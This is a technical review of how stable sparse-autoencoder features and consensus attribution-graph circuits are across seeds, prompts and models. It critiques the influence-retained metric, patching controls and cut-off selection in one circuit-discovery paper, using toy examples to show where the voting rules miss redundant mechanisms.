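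The studies disagree about which SAE architectures are more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs and a close variant the most consistent of the seven types they tested on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent in GPT-2 than SAEs trained with an older sparsity penalty. The studies used different models and tuning, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

Changing $k$ alone can greatly affect how many features are stable across seeds. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable at $k=64$ and 56% at $k=128$, but almost none at $k=256$. Stability was also partly predictable from a single training run. In the same paper, six statistics from one dictionary ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

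In Song and colleagues' data, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most common averaged 0.96. A core of recurring features will therefore tend to favour common concepts over rare ones.

An edge between two features can recur only if both features do, so the losses multiply in circuits. If each feature had a 42% chance of recurring, independently of the others, both ends of an edge would recur 18% of the time, and all the features on a four-feature path 3% of the time. Features that recur may well be connected to each other more often than this assumes, but a feature circuit from a single dictionary is still weaker evidence than its stability under pruning suggests.

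### Noise or missed features

A feature found in only one dictionary might be an accident of training or a real feature that the other runs missed. Paulo and Belrose used a language model to describe each feature, then scored how well the description separated text that activates the feature from text that does not. Features shared by more dictionaries scored higher on average, but many unshared features also scored well. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words.

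Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They cite a theorem under which two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their features, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most $k$ active features and no two sparse combinations give the same activation. The data must also cover enough combinations, and the theorem's sufficient number is

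$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

for a dictionary of $d$ features. For the 16,384 features in their Pythia dictionary, this is about $3.6\times10^{16}$ activations even at $k=2$, while they trained on 500 million tokens. The theorem explains why sparsity could make features reproducible, but it doesn't guarantee that they are in a real language model.

Their experiments on artificial data are more informative, because the true features are known. With 80 true features and SAEs that could learn 160, the SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreed less with each other, at 0.77. The spare capacity allowed several learned features to represent one true feature, and separate runs learned different ones. A feature can therefore be accurate even if it fails to recur. With 800 true features and SAEs that could learn only 80, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.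 Some disagreement was inevitable in this case, because the dictionaries were too small to represent every true feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. They find that unstable features have little effect individually but lie together in low-dimensional regions of activation space that recur between runs. Suppose one dictionary covers a four-dimensional region with four perpendicular features, and another covers it with four equal mixtures of those features, each with a different combination of plus and minus signs. Every feature in one dictionary then has a similarity of 0.5 with every feature in the other, so all eight fail a cut-off of 0.7 even though the two groups span the same region.

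This is good evidence that not every unshared feature is noise. It also suggests that analysts should match groups of features by the region they span, because a vote on single features would discard the whole region. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the unique features from several seeds, which produced more stable SAEs without reducing the variance explained.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, also average the reconstructions of eight SAEs, which is mathematically the same as combining all their features in one large dictionary. The result is a union of features, the opposite of a strict core. For Gemma-2-2B, the ensemble had a stability of 0.63, compared with 0.27 for a single SAE with the same total number of features.

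But this stability measure gives a feature a high score if it has one good match anywhere in the other runs. Gadgil and colleagues compared five ensembles, so each feature could find its match in any of 32 other dictionaries. If every dictionary had an independent 10% chance of learning a feature, at least one of the 32 would contain it 97% of the time. The measure would count that feature as stable, although a vote would give it a score of about 0.1.

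Keeping every feature from every SAE in an ensemble also leaves duplicates. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by ablating 20 gender-related features, the ensemble did worse than the single large SAE in all four tests. They suggest that near-copies of the ablated features remained. A version of the ensemble that trains each SAE on the errors of the previous ones did best in all four tests.

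### One dictionary, many prompts

When the analyst varies the prompts but keeps the same dictionary, features keep their labels and don't need to be matched. Palit, Draye and colleagues did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), using attribution graphs that explain a linear probe. A linear probe is a direction in activation space that separates, for example, toxic from non-toxic text, and its score measures how strongly an activation points that way. Their graphs trace the transcoder features that produce this score rather than those that produce the next token.

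Palit and colleagues built graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, using 100 prompts for each. They then fitted a regression to predict a probe's score from the features in a prompt's graph. The best predictors appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs varied from prompt to prompt. They describe this as a shared core with a changing periphery.

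This core is much looser than a strict one, which would keep only features present in every graph. The two strongest toxicity features each appeared in only about half the prompts, and three of the main truthfulness features appeared in 14 to 21 of 100, so a strict core would contain none of them. The selection method also rules out features present in all 100 graphs, because they can't help explain why the score differs between prompts. Most features are absent from most graphs, so a random feature is an easy baseline to beat.

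The results for reasoning were weaker. Its top features were less common relative to random ones, and the regression explained at most 14% of the variance in the probe's score. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that required several steps of inference and in no graph of a prompt that required only recall. But it also fires on comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may respond to the wording of these questions rather than the inference they require.

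The same problem is clearer in the sentiment results, where the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs but was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the type of text. In their appendix, they also list it as one of the two main toxicity features, and elsewhere they describe it as a detector of expletives and slurs. At least one of these descriptions must be incomplete.

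### Recurrence within and across tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, directly tests whether recurring parts are specific to a task. For each of 1,000 prompts, they take the top 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit contains every node that appears in at least half of the prompt circuits. This is the CIRCUS voting rule, applied to nodes, with prompts in place of thresholds.

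These majority cores were built for six tasks in five models, using two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. Consistency was measured as how much of each prompt's circuit the core covers. Specificity was measured by setting the core's activations to zero and comparing the damage with that from ablating the cores of the other five tasks.

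| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit in the core (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own core (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the cores are consistent but barely task-specific. Ablating another task's core does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Few individual neurons recur, but those that do matter much more for their own task. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved like neurons and were only slightly more consistent, so a strict core of features across many prompts would probably be close to empty.

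Components have low specificity partly because there are few MLP blocks for cores to draw from. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit has about 23 nodes, or about a tenth of the total. In the Gemma-2 models, over nine-tenths of the nodes in EAP-IG cores are MLP blocks, so cores for two unrelated tasks can hardly avoid sharing most of their MLP blocks.

The scoring method affected the cores more than the task did. EAP-IG cores for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP cores for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Some components may therefore recur across prompts only because the method tends to score them highly.

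Recurrence does not guarantee that a component matters. On a Boolean logic task, ablating the components that recurred across prompts did little more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type.

### Subtracting what recurs elsewhere

The comparison with a random set only controls for the damage that any ablation of that size would do. A general-purpose component will usually pass it on every task, because the network needs that component for almost everything. To test specificity, an analyst has to build cores for unrelated tasks with the same settings and subtract what recurs there too. One simple score is

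$$d(e)=s_T(e)-\max_U s_U(e),$$

where $s_T(e)$ is the stability score of an edge or node on the task of interest, and $U$ ranges over the unrelated tasks. Suppose an MLP block scores 1 on the task and 0.98 on an unrelated one, while an attention head scores 0.8 and 0.1. The strict core keeps only the block. After subtraction, the block is left with 0.02 and the head with 0.7, so the head is the better candidate for a task-specific part.

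Li and Subramani ran a version of this control on strict cores of components. They split each pair of cores into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and ablated each part separately. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt unrelated tasks about as much as their own, or more. Subtracting the shared part from a core therefore isolated clearly task-specific components for only one of the six tasks.

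In Llama-3.2-3B, the majority cores for all six tasks had 17 components in common: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads sent 7.9 times more attention to the start-of-text marker than to the body of the prompt, which suggests it has a general function. An MLP block does many jobs, so its presence in two cores doesn't prove that the tasks share a mechanism. But deleting it from the explanation could remove something the behaviour depends on. It is safer to label such components as general-purpose and keep them in the diagram.

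Which features remain in the core also depends on the comparison task. Comparing film reviews with arithmetic problems would leave Palit and colleagues' film-review feature in the sentiment core, while comparing positive with negative reviews would remove it. Their reasoning feature remains after a comparison with recall questions, but might not if those questions were phrased as comparisons. The most useful comparison prompts differ from the originals only in the behaviour being studied.

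Cores chosen by voting across pruning thresholds also need this control, because an influential general-purpose feature will survive strict pruning on any prompt.

### A circuit shared by two models

Features are even harder to match across models, because the decoder vectors lie in different activation spaces. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which studies models trained on code, rejects SAE features as a basis for comparison for this reason.

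Researchers can avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on both models. A crosscoder, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, encodes activations from several layers into one set of features and reconstructs each layer with its own decoder. Researchers have also applied the idea to pairs of models. In a simple version for models A and B,

$$z=f(W_Ax_A+W_Bx_B+b),\qquad \hat{x}_A=D_Az,\qquad \hat{x}_B=D_Bz,$$

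where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' activations for the same input. Each entry of $z$ is one feature with a decoder vector in each model, so it has the same label in both.

Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extend this from single layers to circuits in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026). Their Universal Circuits are cross-layer transcoders trained on pairs of large vision models. For each image class, such as "rabbit", they prune each model's circuit separately and keep the features that survive in both. This intersection is a strict core with two views and typically contains a few hundred features. It achieved 89–98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models.

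Hundreds of other universal features survived in only one model's circuit. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to the two models weighting the same concepts differently. A strict vote excludes these features even though both models represent them.

Joint training favours features that work for both models, so a common dictionary alone is weak evidence that the models compute in the same way. The intersection is better evidence because it includes only features important enough to survive pruning in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without any gradient steps in the new model, which would be difficult if the shared features had unrelated functions in the two networks.

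High accuracy from the intersection doesn't show that its features are specific to one class. Features for fur or object outlines could appear in the circuits of many animals. Subtracting the features that recur in other classes' circuits would show how much of the "rabbit" circuit is specific to rabbits.

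## Core size against explanatory coverage

An analyst can shrink a strict core almost without limit by adding stricter configurations, so a small core is impressive only if it still accounts for much of the behaviour. Parekh reports that CIRCUS cores are about 40 times smaller than the union and cover almost as much. The sizes are easy to check, but the coverage figures do not match the formula given for them.

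### Influence retained

The paper measures coverage as influence retained (IR), the total absolute weight of the edges in a circuit divided by the total for the whole graph:

$$\mathrm{IR}(S)=\frac{\sum_{e\in S}|w_e|}{\sum_{e\in E}|w_e|},$$

where $S$ is the circuit's edge set, $E$ is the set of all edges and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. As in the pruning algorithm, the sign of a weight makes no difference.

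Suppose the eight edges *a* to *h* from the earlier example make up the whole graph and have weights 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a total of 20. The coverage of each circuit is then:

| Circuit | Edges | Weight | IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| Core at 0.75 | 4 | 15 | 75% |
| View 1 | 4 | 14 | 70% |
| View 2 | 4 | 13 | 65% |
| View 3 | 5 | 16 | 80% |
| View 4 | 4 | 12 | 60% |
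| Union | 8 | 20 | 100% |

The strict core lies inside every view, so it cannot cover more than any of them. The core at 0.75 covers more than the three views of its size because it contains the four heaviest edges. Sorting the edges by weight would also find those four. Under this formula, no circuit of $k$ edges can cover more than the $k$ heaviest, so a vote can at best match this ranking.

### Reported sizes and coverage

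For the prompt "The capital of France is", Parekh's strict core has 625 edges, 2.5% of the union, and an IR of 0.78. The table adds the second-round circuits and the results from the $5\times5$ grid, which appear to come from the same graph:

| Circuit | Edges | IR |
|---|---|---|
| Strict core, 25 views | 180 | 0.72 |
| Strict core, three nested views | 625 | 0.78 |
| Core at 0.5, 25 views | 1,588 | 0.82 |
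| Strict core without the tightest nested view | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Core at 0.2, 25 views | 8,178 | 0.90 |
| Core plus second round, compact | 9,546 | 0.91 |
| Core plus second round, pruned | 18,690 | 0.94 |
| Core plus second round, full | 36,350 | 0.96 |

The IR of the 25-view strict core had a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.72 to 0.74. Across 20 prompts, strict cores from the three nested views had 625 to 1,288 edges, with a mean IR of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.77.

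IR rises by about 0.1 for every tenfold increase in circuit size, and all eight circuits fall within about 0.01 of that trend, even though they come from quite different procedures, including a second round that ignores recurrence. On this prompt, a circuit's IR therefore mostly reflects how many edges it has and provides little evidence about whether recurrence is a good way to choose them.

Comparing circuits of equal size removes this effect. The 625 edges with the highest influence had an IR of 0.73, against 0.78 for the core. Parekh also ranked edges by stability multiplied by influence. This ranking did better than influence alone at 400 edges (0.71 against 0.67), the same at 625 and 1,250, and slightly worse at 2,500 (0.84 against 0.86).

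However, the comparison at 625 edges doesn't test voting, because that core comes from the nested thresholds and is therefore just the tightest single view. Its higher IR suggests that pruning nodes first and edges second works better than ranking edges alone. The analyst also partly chooses its coverage, because each threshold sets a target for how much influence to keep.

Parekh's later results on Gemma compare voting with a stronger baseline. For each of 50 prompts, Parekh picked the single configuration with the best score after seeing the results, and this configuration beat the core on 44 of them. An analyst could not make that choice in advance, but the result shows that the core was seldom the best circuit available.

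### Why the printed formula cannot be right

Parekh's earlier version also divides up the influence of the edges in the union for the same prompt, using the older definition of contingent edges:

| Edges | Number | Share of the union's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 625 | 47.2% |
| Contingent | 6,214 | 45.2% |
| Unlabelled | 18,639 | 7.6% |

These shares add up to 100%, as they should if influence is additive. The whole graph has at least as much influence as the union, so the core has at most 47.2% of the graph's influence. An IR of 0.78 must therefore measure something other than this share.

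The shares are easier to interpret than the IR. On average, a core edge carries about ten times as much influence as a contingent one, but the strict core leaves out more than half of the union's influence. The contingent edges together carry almost as much influence as the core, and the paper warns that edges with low agreement are not mere noise. Parekh's description of the discarded edges as "mostly noise" in a blog post is fair only for the 18,639 unlabelled edges.

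The comparison with random circuits raises a bigger problem. A random draw of 625 edges from the union should contain about a fortieth of the union's weight, giving an IR of around 0.025. According to the paper's abstract, cores consistently outperform random baselines, but on many Gemma prompts, random draws of equal size matched or beat the core. That could hardly happen if Parekh had compared circuits by their share of absolute weight.

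The best single configuration beat the strict core on only 44 of the 50 prompts, which is also odd. Every view contains the strict core, so if Parekh compared the views at their full size, the best one should have won on all 50, apart from rare ties.

#### A possible explanation

Parekh may have recalculated influence inside each circuit. One of the paper's checks removes a single edge, recomputes the graph's total influence and records the drop. If total influence were a sum of edge weights, the drop would equal the removed edge's weight and recomputing would be unnecessary. So Parekh probably measured influence along paths to the output, as the pruning algorithm does.

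If the calculation also rescales each node's incoming edges again after removing some, the surviving edges take over the share of the missing ones. In the toy graph from the start of this report, the logit receives 3 from a feature and −1 from a token, and the feature receives 2 from the token and 2 from an error node. The influences of the feature, token and error node add up to 1.75. Keeping only one edge gives very different results under the three measures:

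| Edge kept | Share of absolute weight | Share of path influence | Share of path influence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature to logit | 37.5% | 43% | 57% |
| Token to logit | 12.5% | 14% | 57% |

After rescaling, either edge supplies all of the logit's input, so its source has an influence of 1 and the circuit scores 1/1.75. The measure no longer distinguishes a strong edge from a weak one, which would explain how random circuits could compete with the core and how 180 edges from a graph of more than 36,000 could score 0.72.

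This explanation conflicts with Parekh's statement that IR always lies between 0 and 1. Keeping the edges from the token to the feature and from the feature to the logit would give both sources an influence of 1, for a score of 2/1.75, or 114%. The code would settle the matter, but according to the paper it is in a supplement, and the blog post doesn't link to it. The post adds to the uncertainty by describing coverage in yet another way, as how well the circuit's influence matches "the full model's behavior".

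Until it is clear how the IR values were calculated, they are useful only for rough comparisons within the paper. Readers can't safely treat them as the percentage of a computation that a core explains, or compare them with the faithfulness scores of other circuit methods, which come from interventions on the model.

### Testing the core in the real model

Parekh's activation-patching experiments do not depend on the IR formula. On each of 20 prompts, Parekh corrupted the residual stream by zeroing it at random combinations of layer and token position, then restored the clean values at the positions of the core's nodes. Recovery is how much the correct token's logit rises above its value in the corrupted run.

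| Positions restored | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Core nodes | 19.4 |
| Random nodes | 6.8 |
| Matched nodes | 1.6 |

The core recovered 57% as much as the union. It beat the random nodes on 18 of the 20 prompts and the matched nodes on 17. These results are the paper's best evidence that the core matters to the model's behavior. The 57% figure is also a more conservative estimate of coverage than the mean IR of 0.83, although it applies only to nodes.

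The table of patching results lists three configurations, which suggests they are the nested family again. If so, the experiment tests the strictest pruning setting, and the results would have been the same without a vote. Parekh would need to repeat the experiment on cores from crossed thresholds to find out whether voting selects more important nodes than pruning does.

The patching method also favours the core. The residual stream at a given layer and position carries the outputs of all earlier layers at that position, so restoring it restores far more than the features in the core. At the extreme, restoring the last layer at the last token fully restores the model's prediction. The strongest edges into the logit often come from late-layer features at the last token, so a core is likely to include nodes near that point, while a random set may not. A fairer control would include the same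 number of late-layer nodes at the last token. The matched nodes did worse than the random ones, so they were not a harder control, whatever Parekh matched them on.

Short prompts make this problem worse. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a six-token prompt has only 156 combinations of layer and position. The union can contain hundreds of features, many at the same layer and position, and restoring all of those locations probably restores most of the network. If so, the 57% is close to the core's share of a full recovery. The comparison doesn't test the core's edges, because restoring a location also restores its connections to everything downstream.

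#### Other interventions

The results are weaker when Parekh corrupts half the positions with activations from another prompt, a less disruptive change than zeros.

| Positions restored | Recovery, zeros | Recovery, other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Core nodes | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| Random nodes | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Matched nodes | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The core still has the highest average, but it beat the random nodes on only 12 of 20 prompts and the matched nodes on 13. Chance alone would often produce splits at least this uneven (p = 0.50 and 0.26). A few prompts with large gains account for much of the core's average advantage.

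Ablation separates the sets even less. Removing the core's nodes lowered the target logit by 22.2 on average, compared with 20.1 for random nodes and 16.1 for matched nodes. Removing random nodes therefore lowered the logit about 90% as much as removing the core. Restoring core nodes helps much more than restoring random ones, but the model's output also depends on many nodes outside the core.

The earlier version's summary table gives the wrong mean difference (12.6) and p-value (0.0004) for the 17 wins against matched nodes. Those values belong to the comparison with random nodes. The correct values are 17.8 and 0.0026, which do not change the conclusion. The same version's ceiling of 22.2 on recovery is also wrong, because the union later reached 34.2.

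The paper's evidence that consensus makes coverage more consistent across prompts is also unclear. Parekh reports a narrower confidence interval for the core's mean IR (0.074 wide) than for a single configuration's (0.103 wide), but also says that the core's IR varied more from prompt to prompt. With the same number of prompts, greater variation should give a wider interval. The core's reported standard deviation of 0.054 over 20 prompts would give an interval about 0.05 wide, which matches neither reported width.

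### The claims in the ICML abstract

Parekh's 2026 ICML abstract gives different headline results. It claims that the core is 28 times smaller than the union, retains 86% of the graph's "causal influence" and has an advantage on 94% of Gemma prompts and 95% of Llama prompts. It also reports a replication on 50 reasoning tasks in arithmetic, common sense and science.

This was probably a workshop paper. Its URL on the conference website has the same form as those of workshop items such as ICML's *Contributed spotlights* (2026), whereas the URLs of main-conference papers, such as the one by Anani and colleagues, mark them as posters. The website does not make clear which workshop the paper belonged to.

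The abstract does not define the 86% or name the baseline that the core beats on 94% of prompts. If the 86% is another IR value, calling it causal overstates the result, because IR is calculated on the attribution graph without changing anything in the model. Patching can show that the core's positions matter, but it doesn't show that their share of graph influence equals their share of causal effect.

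#### The faithfulness guarantee

Parekh also claims to prove that the less influence a circuit retains, the less faithful it is. Under the printed formula, this can't hold for every circuit, because positive and negative edges can cancel. Suppose a logit has three incoming edges that contribute +5, +3 and −3, for a total of 5, and removing an edge sets its contribution to zero:

| Edges kept | IR | Logit | Error |
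|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 45% | 5 | 0 |
| +5, +3 | 73% | 8 | 3 |
| +5, +3, −3 | 100% | 5 | 0 |

Going from one edge to two raises the IR from 45% to 73% but makes the circuit less faithful. In this example, removing edges can't change the logit by more than their total absolute weight, so the error is at most 6 when only the +5 edge remains and at most 3 when the +3 edge remains too. A high IR therefore rules out a large error, but the error can still be small when the IR is low.

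If Parekh's theorem is a limit of this kind, it could be correct and useful, but it would apply only to the attribution graph. Extending it to the original model would require a separate bound on how much the graph's linear effects differ from the effects of real interventions. Ameisen and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.72 between the two, which does not provide that bound.

#### Flagging unreliable outputs

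The abstract proposes using the fraction of influence retained to decide which model outputs a person should check. It reports a precision of 0.78, meaning that 78% of flagged outputs needed checking, and a recall of 0.90, meaning that the method flagged 90% of the outputs that needed checking.

How good this result is depends on how many outputs need checking. If 200 in 1,000 do, the method would catch 180 of them with about 51 false alarms, which would be impressive. If 750 in 1,000 do, flagging 90% of all outputs at random would perform almost as well, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90.

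The method should also beat the simplest alternative, flagging answers to which the model gives a low probability. In Parekh's earlier experiments on 20 prompts, IR and the probability of the target token had a rank correlation of 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.89. IR may therefore mostly repeat information that is already in the model's output.

Parekh reports an overhead of 16% with no extra model runs, which probably assumes that the attribution graph already exists. By default, the library from Hanna and colleagues traces up to 7,500 features per prompt in batches of 256, or about 30 batches of backward passes. A deployed system that doesn't otherwise build attribution graphs would have an overhead far above 16%.

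### Choosing the cut-off from a curve

The same cut-off $\tau$ may not suit every prompt or set of configurations. A sensible way to choose $\tau$ is to build the core at every cut-off that gives a different result (at most one per view), measure each core and look at the whole curve.

#### What to measure

The curve needs a causal measure as well as size, because an edge's influence on the graph helps determine whether it enters the core. The most direct causal measure is the core's faithfulness. For attribution graphs, measuring faithfulness requires removing individual edges from the replacement model, which Parekh leaves to future work. For now, an analyst can ablate the features outside the core in the original model, but this tests only the nodes, not the connections between them.

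The result also depends on which part of the model's output the test covers. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) introduce s-Trace, which estimates which subgraph of a given size $s$ best approximates the full model's output. In a variety of language models, they find that a small subgraph, mostly of nodes in early layers, can reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most probable tokens). Larger subgraphs add a distinct second phase of the computation.

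A core tested only on the correct token might reach high coverage while missing computation that shapes the rest of the distribution. That is fine if the analyst wants to explain how the model chose its top answer. To explain the model's uncertainty between answers, it is better to use a measure that compares whole distributions, such as KL divergence.

#### The trouble with elbows

Parekh plots size and IR against the cut-off for the 25-view grid and calls the result an elbow curve, meaning that the gains seem to level off. Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.5 adds 1,408 edges and raises IR by 0.10, while lowering it further to 0.2 adds 6,590 edges and raises IR by only 0.08. A cut-off near 0.5 therefore looks like a natural stopping point.

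IR grows by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in core size. A curve like this always appears to have an elbow when plotted against the number of edges, but the elbow moves if the plot covers a wider range and disappears on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore a poor basis for choosing $\tau$.

A target set in advance is easier to defend. Hanna and colleagues aimed for a faithfulness of 0.85. The analyst can set a similar target and use the highest cut-off whose core reaches it, which gives the smallest such core. If even the union falls short, changing the cut-off will not help, and the analyst needs more lenient configurations.

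#### Comparing at equal size

A core should also be compared with other circuits of the same size, since almost any method can improve its coverage by keeping more edges. At each cut-off, the analyst can test:

- the same number of edges with the highest influence
- a single view with its thresholds adjusted to give the same size
- many random draws of that size from the union

The single view is the most useful comparison for judging the vote. If it performs as well as the core, the analyst could have obtained an equally good circuit from one configuration. The random draws show whether the measure can distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. If they score as highly as the core, as they did on many of Parekh's Gemma prompts, the measure needs to be re-examined before anyone uses it to choose a cut-off.

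Suppose an analyst obtains these invented results:

| Cut-off | Edges | Core's faithfulness | Best single view of the same size | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 600 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

With a target of 0.85, the analyst would choose a cut-off of 0.75, the only one in the table where the vote adds anything. Reporting only the strict core would make voting look useless, but reporting only the core at 0.75 would hide how much its advantage depends on size.

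Choosing the cut-off $\tau$ and testing it on the same prompts would exaggerate the core's performance, just as choosing the best single configuration afterwards exaggerated that configuration's performance in Parekh's comparison. The analyst can instead choose both $\tau$ and the competing configuration on one group of prompts and compare them on another. Each prompt has its own attribution graph, so the edges will differ, but the selection rules can stay the same.

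The published result should include the full curve, the list of configurations, and each edge's stability score. Readers who need a more complete circuit can then lower the cut-off themselves.

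## When the consensus rule discards a genuine mechanism

An edge can fail a consensus vote even though the model relies on it. This may happen because another edge can do the same job, the configurations test for different kinds of dependence, the model uses the edge on only some prompts, or the edge's effect is small. These causes leave different patterns of stability scores, so an analyst can often find out why an edge failed before deciding whether to exclude it.

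### Interchangeable routes

Suppose a behaviour needs edge *r* and also either *p* or *q*. The circuits {*r*, *p*} and {*r*, *q*} both reproduce it, and a discovery method that looks for small circuits will return one or the other. If half the views contain *p* and the other half contain *q*, then *r* scores 1, and *p* and *q* each score 0.5. The strict core is {*r*}, which doesn't reproduce the behaviour, so the intersection of sufficient circuits isn't always sufficient.

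Every view contains *p* or *q*, but the vote counts each edge separately, so neither score reflects this. This problem, known as vote splitting, gets worse with more alternatives. If each view contains exactly one of *k* interchangeable edges, and all *k* appear equally often, each scores 1/*k*. When there are two such edges, both land in the contingent tier, where readers can still see them, but when there are three, each scores 0.33 and CIRCUS labels them all noise.

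Whether lowering the cut-off helps depends partly on luck. If *p* appears in 48 of 100 views and *q* in 52, a cut-off of 0.5 gives {*r*, *q*}, which works, but 0.55 gives only {*r*}.

#### When an intersection is safe

We assume for now that adding edges to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. A circuit is minimal if it is sufficient but no smaller part of it is sufficient. Every sufficient circuit then contains at least one minimal circuit.

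The intersection of all sufficient circuits is itself sufficient only if the model has exactly one minimal circuit for the behaviour. If there is only one, every sufficient circuit contains it, so the intersection is that minimal circuit. If there are two, $M_1$ and $M_2$, the intersection lies inside $M_1\cap M_2$. Neither minimal circuit can contain the other, so the intersection is strictly smaller than $M_1$ and, because $M_1$ is minimal, cannot be sufficient.

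Under the same assumption, an edge belongs to every sufficient circuit exactly when removing that edge alone from the full model breaks the behaviour. A strict vote over all sufficient circuits therefore tests whether each edge is necessary. It misses redundant edges, just as corrupting one of two redundant heads fails to reveal that head's role, because the other can still produce the behaviour.

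Real networks don't always satisfy the assumption, because an added edge can push the output the wrong way. Wu and colleagues give an extreme example from one subject-verb agreement prompt. With 31 edges, the circuit's faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but adding more edges raised the error to about 80. The result above therefore describes an idealised network, although the counterexample with *p* and *q* doesn't depend on the assumption.

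#### How common alternative circuits are

Networks small enough to search exhaustively usually contain many sufficient circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. Some of these may differ only by edges that do nothing, so the network probably has fewer than 85 distinct ways to compute XOR.

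The researchers also counted the ways of assigning a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

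*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* reports similar results in small Boolean networks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

These networks have two inputs and very simple tasks, so the counts don't carry over to language models. A circuit that matches a language model on thousands of varied prompts has to satisfy far more constraints. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the difference in scale but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

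They also question whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the behaviour can use either {*r*, *p*} or {*r*, *q*}. This is a good reason to accept several circuits, but it doesn't justify the strict core, because {*r*} alone is not a working circuit.

#### Backup heads

Language models have redundancy too. The IOI circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small includes backup name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output if an ablation disables the heads that normally do so.

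Unlike *p* and *q* in the earlier example, a backup head contributes little while the main heads are working. A method that scores edges in the intact model may therefore omit it from every view. Its edges then score 0 instead of 0.5, and lowering the cut-off cannot recover them.

#### Greedy search and fixed scores

Whether interchangeable edges split the vote depends on how the discovery method removes edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, demonstrate this with a toy transformer in which two attention heads each contribute 1 to a unit that computes

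$$m(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x).$$

The unit outputs 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is, so it acts as an OR gate. ACDC first removes one head's edge and, because the output doesn't change, deletes it permanently. The other head is now the only source, so removing its edge changes the output and ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests the heads in the opposite order, it keeps the first head's edge instead.

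EAP instead scores each edge with the rest of the network intact. Both heads are active, so $x=2$, where the slope of $m$ is zero, and EAP gives neither edge any score. If an analyst ran each method many times, with ACDC testing the edges in random order, the votes would look quite different:

| Method | Edges kept in one run | Stability score of each edge |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC in random order | one | about 0.5 |
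| EAP at the clean input | none | 0 |

Pruning a fixed attribution graph avoids the order dependence of ACDC, which tests edges one at a time. An edge's weight is its contribution to the target's input, before the target responds to the total. Two features that each contribute 1 therefore get equal weights, even if either alone would be enough. Any threshold then keeps or removes both edges, unless a tie at the cutoff has to be broken.

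The pruning algorithm divides a target's input among all its sources, so ten equal edges each get a tenth. A step that the model carries out through ten parallel edges can therefore disappear at a strict threshold, even though a single edge carrying the same total would have survived.

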